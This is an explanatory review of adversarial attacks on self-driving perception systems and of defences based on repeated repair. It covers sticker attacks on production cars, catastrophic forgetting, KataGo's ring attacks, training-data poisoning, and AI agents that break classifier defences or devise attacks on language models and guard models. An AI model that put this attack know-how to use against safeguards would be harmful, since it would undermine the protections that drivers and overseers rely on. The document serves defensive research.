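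Results from tests on production cars were less alarming. Wang, Xie and colleagues put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, then drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past them in an empty rooftop car park. They couldn't examine the cars' software, so they developed the attacks on two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. Three attack methods, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign made 30 tests, each repeated three times.

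The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 cases and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes. Transfer rates between research models were therefore a poor guide both to how often the attacks would work on these cars and to which attack would work best.

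One possible reason for the low success rate is that the cars remember signs. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Hiding a sign from such a car therefore requires an attack to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while creating a fake sign requires only one success.

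If there are *m* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *x*, independently, then

$$P(\text{hide})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-x)^m$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the detector at each of five moments, it succeeds in hiding a sign 3% of the time and in faking one 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to one published method, using detection rates measured outdoors. They predicted that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector would succeed 45.1% of the time in hiding a stop sign and 87.6% of the time in faking one. When the attack had to transfer to other detectors, the predicted rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

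These are predictions, and the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. The formula also treats the moments as independent, but every attack on a real car worked in either all three runs or none. If success at one moment makes success at the next more likely, memory protects less against hiding and helps fake signs less than the formula predicts. Still, brief fakes can work, since a Tesla stopped for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement.

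Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks, because the only car without it resisted every attack. The only car that an attack fooled had memory. With so few cars, differences between their detectors could matter more than memory.

The test conditions probably also favoured the cars. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30, so the detector had many more chances to find the sign. But the temporary signs weren't on any map, so a car that checks a map might do better on a real road. The tests recorded what the car displayed to the driver, which doesn't show whether it would have braked. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least a third of US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition, but that figure counts all sales by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

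### When another system can brake

A car may avoid a crash even after its perception system has failed. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated such failures in OpenPilot, software that owners can add to more than 300 car models. They altered the network's outputs directly instead of generating patches, making the car ahead seem further away, bending the planned path, or both. The size of these changes matched what earlier patch attacks had achieved.

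Without safety mechanisms, every attacked run ended in an accident. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly. The table gives the share of accidents that each safety mechanism prevented.

| Safety mechanism | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking using its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
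| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

A separate sensor raised the share of accidents prevented from one in five to all of them, but only when the danger was straight ahead. A car that steers out of its lane leaves less time to react, and emergency braking isn't designed for that situation. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the steering accidents.

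When both attacks ran together, the driver alone did better than all three mechanisms combined. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver's steering. But the command limits may have mattered at least as much, since in their results a driver with those limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38% of accidents.

### Errors that later stages make worse

Most of the published work doesn't test for these effects. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which only four had been tested on a system with sensor fusion. Simplified research systems also leave out safeguards that fuller ones have. Apollo, for example, uses its learned motion predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked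 car seem about to pull out might therefore work when the predictor is tested by itself but fail in Apollo.

Other features of the same systems, such as motion prediction, give attackers new options. An attacker who can't create a fake car within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR could place one further away that appears to be moving into the vehicle's path. If the attacker could keep the false movement consistent over several frames, the predicted path would give the vehicle an immediate reason to brake, even though the fake car was still distant.

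Apollo and Autoware both use an object's type when tracking it. In a demonstration on recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker they used discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the system to predict the car's motion. The car never disappeared from the detector's output, so a test that measured only missed objects would have recorded no failure. The researchers inserted the wrong labels directly, but a physical attack would have to produce them at the right moments.

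Some newer driving models go from images to a planned path without a separate tracker, so this kind of filtering may not protect them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two such models that also reason in words. It reports that, in tests where the car's actions affected what it saw next, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time on Alpamayo1 and 48% on Alpamayo1.5. Physical limits can still weaken such attacks. In *Off the Rails* (2026), adversarial patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, although digital perturbations did much more damage to the same planner.

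### Attacks on deployed systems

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently fooling a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Tests published in 2025 by Wang, Xie and colleagues better show how widely such attacks work, because they included several cars, unaltered signs for comparison and repeated runs. One of the methods that failed on all four cars had previously fooled a commercial car in a test by the method's designers.

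At the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in an adversarial pattern past a camera made by Flock, whose products read licence plates and identify vehicles. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026), the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently didn't classify it as a car. Swearingen had run about 31 million tests while developing the pattern, but this was a single public trial, and a video of it had not yet come out. The trial didn't measure how often the pattern works at other distances or angles, or on other cameras.

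Carscoops also describes a clear sticker that the journalist Benn Jordan used to make a licence plate unreadable to software but still readable to people. The article gives no success rate for that either. In both cases, the camera still recorded the car, so a person reviewing the footage could see it. An automatic search for the vehicle might miss it, which is enough for someone who wants to avoid being tracked.

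Researchers or journalists staged all of these attacks. Malicious attacks would be hard to recognise, since a car that misses an altered sign may leave the same record as one that misses an ordinary sign. The lack of confirmed malicious cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

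## Can a defender keep up by repairing the model again and again?

A developer can repair a model after an attack breaks it. Makers of antivirus software send out updates because they don't expect this year's version to stop next year's viruses. A car maker that can update its vehicles remotely could treat attacks on perception the same way. A targeted defence would then only have to last until the next update, and how fast the maker responds would matter more than whether an attack eventually succeeds. Retraining has already helped against adversarial patches, at least those that nobody had redesigned to fool the retrained model.

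### A standard that allows temporary failure

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turn this idea into a standard that researchers can test. Since even the best model on MultiRobustBench was only 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, they doubt that any single model will resist every attack people invent. Their alternative, adversarial resilience, lets a model do badly for a limited time. If a new attack appears at time *t*, the developer has to meet two limits:

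$$L(M_t,K)\le\delta_u,\qquad L(M_{t+\Delta t},K)\le\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k\le\delta_u$$

*K* is the set of existing attacks, including the new one, *M* is the model in use at a given time, and *L* is its error rate under those attacks. A developer might accept errors on 60% of attacked images (δᵤ) when the new attack first appears, but require an updated model to reduce that to 30% (δₖ) within a week (Δ*t*). The model must also stay accurate on ordinary images and robust to older attacks.

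In the hardest version of the problem, the developer has only the altered images the system received, without correct labels or clean originals. Dai and colleagues also define an easier version, in which the developer learns how the attack works, for example from a published paper. The developer can then apply the attack to labelled training images to make as many examples as needed.

### Learning the new attack and forgetting the old one

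Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested the easier version. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model against L2 changes, then updated it three times as they introduced small image warps, L∞ changes and colour shifts. One set of updates used only the newest attack. Another also replayed older attacks, favouring those that still caused the most errors, and added a penalty explained below. The table gives accuracy under each attack and when the attacker can choose the most effective of the four for each image.

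| Method | Newest attack in training | L2 | Warps | L∞ | Colour | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | L2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Newest only | Warps | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Newest only | L∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Newest only | Colour | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Replay and penalty | L2 | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
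| Replay and penalty | Warps | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| Replay and penalty | L∞ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Replay and penalty | Colour | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Training on only the newest attack undid earlier repairs, an effect machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy under warps rose from 2% to 55%, then fell back to 4% over the next two updates.

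The penalty discourages the model from changing its logits *h* much when an attacker changes the image:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\big\|h(x')-h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

*C*(*xᵢ*) contains the permitted changes to image *xᵢ*, *m* is the number of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is small if neither attack can move the logits far. But training limits this movement only for known attacks, so the proof doesn't guarantee protection against a new one. In this experiment, the penalty still raised the first model's accuracy under warps from 2% to 48% before that model had trained on any warps.

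That first model already scored 31.3% when the attacker could choose any of the four attacks, and three rounds of repair added less than four percentage points. The first repair halved the score, because training on warps made the model much weaker against L∞ changes, which the developer hadn't yet encountered. Repairing a model against one attack can therefore make it more vulnerable to others.

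Each update took about three hours, and the whole sequence took 27 hours, including 17 for the first model. Training a new model on the most damaging of the four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.4%. On two other image collections, training from scratch gave better results than repeated updates.

Other methods keep separate components for different attacks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) uses a network to select the components that process each image. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, its model was 61% to 64% accurate under each one, compared with 55% to 58% for the best earlier method. Most of the seven are different ways of finding small pixel changes, so they are probably easier to learn together than warps and colour shifts. An attacker who knows the design could also try to make the network select the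 wrong components.

Developers may have few examples of a new attack to learn from. In *Continual Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) updated a defence with ten attacked images per class at each stage. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over all the attacks introduced so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% as eight more were added. A version with plenty of examples and a separate model for each attack stayed at about 95%, so the decline came largely from limited data and memory. The attackers knew the original classifier but not the defence, so the figures are a poor guide to adaptive attacks. Ten images per class is very little training data, but on a road someone would have to notice, record and correctly label the attack behind each image.

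### Nine rounds of repair in Go

The longest test of repeated repair comes from the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. An earlier attacking program, weak enough to lose to amateurs, had beaten KataGo in 97% of games. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then captured the ring.

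KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat it. They also had an attacker and KataGo take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how new attackers did against the repaired programs. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and it needs only about 64 to be superhuman.

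| Repaired program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the contest's last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
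| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker in the contest when it searched at least 16 positions per move, because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training against them. But KataGo never learned a general defence and kept losing to new versions of the rings, which people see as much the same trick and can easily learn to defend against.

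Nine rounds of repair made some attacks harder. When the repaired KataGo searched 4,096 positions, the separately trained attacker almost never won, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired program at that level. When KataGo searched only 256, the separately trained attacker needed less computation to start winning than the original had. This attacker used under 5% of the computation used to produce the repaired program.

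Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A ring attack adapted to this program won 78% of games against it, so changing the type of network did not remove the weakness.

Go programs should be easier to defend than perception systems. The rules are exact, the program can generate unlimited practice games, and an attacker can only make legal moves. A Go program also needn't lose ordinary playing strength to become robust, while adversarially trained image models usually lose some accuracy on clean images. If repair doesn't remove one well-understood weakness in Go, there is little reason to expect a few rounds of repair to remove every weakness of a car's detector.

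The win rates from Go don't carry over to perception systems. A Go attacker can react to the program's moves throughout a game and practise against an exact copy. Someone using a sticker to fool a car has to commit to one pattern that works from many distances, and the car may have other sensors. But KataGo can spend extra time searching before a difficult move, which a detector processing 10 or 30 frames a second can't do.

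### How long the system stays exposed

Repair can be worthwhile even if it never ends, provided that the system spends little time exposed. Suppose an attacker needs *s* days to find an attack on each new version and uses it immediately. The developer then takes *d* days to notice, *r* to retrain, *v* to validate the new model and *u* to install it in every vehicle. The system is exposed for *W* days in each cycle, and for a share *F* of the time overall:

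$$W=d+r+v+u,\qquad F=\frac{W}{s+W}$$

If each exposed day causes an average harm of *h*, the expected harm is *hW* for each attack and 365*hF* a year. These invented figures show which delays matter most:

| Situation | Find attack | Notice | Retrain | Validate and install | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 days | 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 50% |
| Retraining takes an hour | 60 days | 30 days | 1 hour | 29 days | 50% |
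| Developer notices sooner | 60 days | 3 days | 1 day | 29 days | 35% |
| Attacker works faster | 6 days | 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 91% |
| Both | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day | 29 days | 85% |
| Both, with faster installation | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day | 3 days | 54% |

Most studies of repair report retraining time and accuracy, but in this example retraining hardly affects the result. Noticing the attack matters much more, and the published methods mostly assume that someone has already noticed it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 study that a developer would need a good monitoring system to discover attacks already in use. Discovering them would be difficult on a road, where an attack can look like an ordinary error. If nobody notices the attack, the repair never starts and *d* has no limit.

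Cutting validation time is also risky, because an update changes how the model handles ordinary scenes as well as attacked ones. The first repair in the CIFAR-10 experiment halved accuracy under the attacker's best choice. A car maker that skipped testing to respond faster might cause more crashes than the attack would.

The model assumes that the attacker starts again after every update. But an attacker who has found two unrelated weaknesses can switch to the second as soon as the first stops working, which makes *s* zero. Repeated repair favours the defender if each round makes the next attack harder to find. If *s* doubled every time while *W* stayed at 60 days, the exposed share would fall from 50% to 33% and then 20%. The Go results only partly support this possibility, because the effort needed for an attack rose against deep search but not against shallow search.

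The acceptable amount of exposure depends on *h*. Dai and colleagues' 2024 examples include filters for harmful posts on social media. If a perturbed post gets past the filter, the site can delete it later and update the filter, so a few days of vulnerability may be tolerable. Vulnerability is harder to tolerate in a car because a collision can't be undone. Redundancy and consistency checks can reduce the harm done while the car's model is still vulnerable.

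Attackers can also target the updates. If a system learns from images collected in use, an attacker can submit images meant to damage the next version, which researchers call poisoning. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes six poisoning attacks designed to interfere with later rounds of training, and reports 4,480 simulations on small image collections. Human review of new training data would make poisoning harder but would also slow the defender's response.

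### AI agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time, which kept *s* fairly high. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do this work. An agent receives the description and code of an image-classifier defence and has to produce perturbed images that defeat it.

According to an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) chose the defences by searching about 612,000 papers and narrowing them down to 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of that code didn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches people to evaluate robustness.

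| Attacker | Real-world defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. Much of the difficulty seems to come from understanding messy research code, so better programming skills should help attackers.

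Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. They also warn that a successful attack doesn't prove the original defence fails, since some of their implementations were simplified or used poorly chosen settings.

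These scores are old for a fast-moving field. The newest model on the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out before Opus 4. Agents available in late 2026 would probably break many more than 37%. Agents can already improve on published attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

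Agents would save an attacker less time on a road than in the benchmark. They can write the code and optimise a pattern, but someone still has to print it, test it from a moving car and find out whether it affects braking. Agents in the benchmark also get the defence's code, which a car maker can keep private for a while.

### The same agents working for the defender

A developer can run these agents before release, with full access to the model and without printing anything. Any weakness fixed at this stage causes no exposure. This is the most promising form of repeated repair because the developer doesn't have to wait for a real attack.

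The best evidence so far comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker and a defender against each other and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. The paper reports high robustness across many tests but calls the problem "far from solved".

*DARWIN* (2026) measured how well this kind of training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. It developed an attacker together with a guard, a model that protects another model. Attack families left out of training succeeded against the guard 54% of the time when the pool of attack strategies had reached 50, and 26% when it had reached 200. A comparison guard trained against a fixed pool of 50 strategies still let 49% through. Continued training against new attacks thus about halved the success rate of unfamiliar ones, but about a quarter still succeeded.

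The developer's advantage shrinks if a model has many weaknesses. Suppose it has 20, and automated testing has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so there would usually be at least one left for an attacker to find. Testing would still lengthen the attacker's search, and might leave only weaknesses that are hard to exploit with a sticker or a laser.

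### What official guidance and law require

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, names three kinds of defence against adversarial inputs that have held up relatively well: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It warns that all three trade some accuracy for robustness and take extra computation.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the idea of resilience. It requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. A developer that only hardened its model before release could fall short of these requirements. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require it.

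The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to those in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. When the Commission writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.
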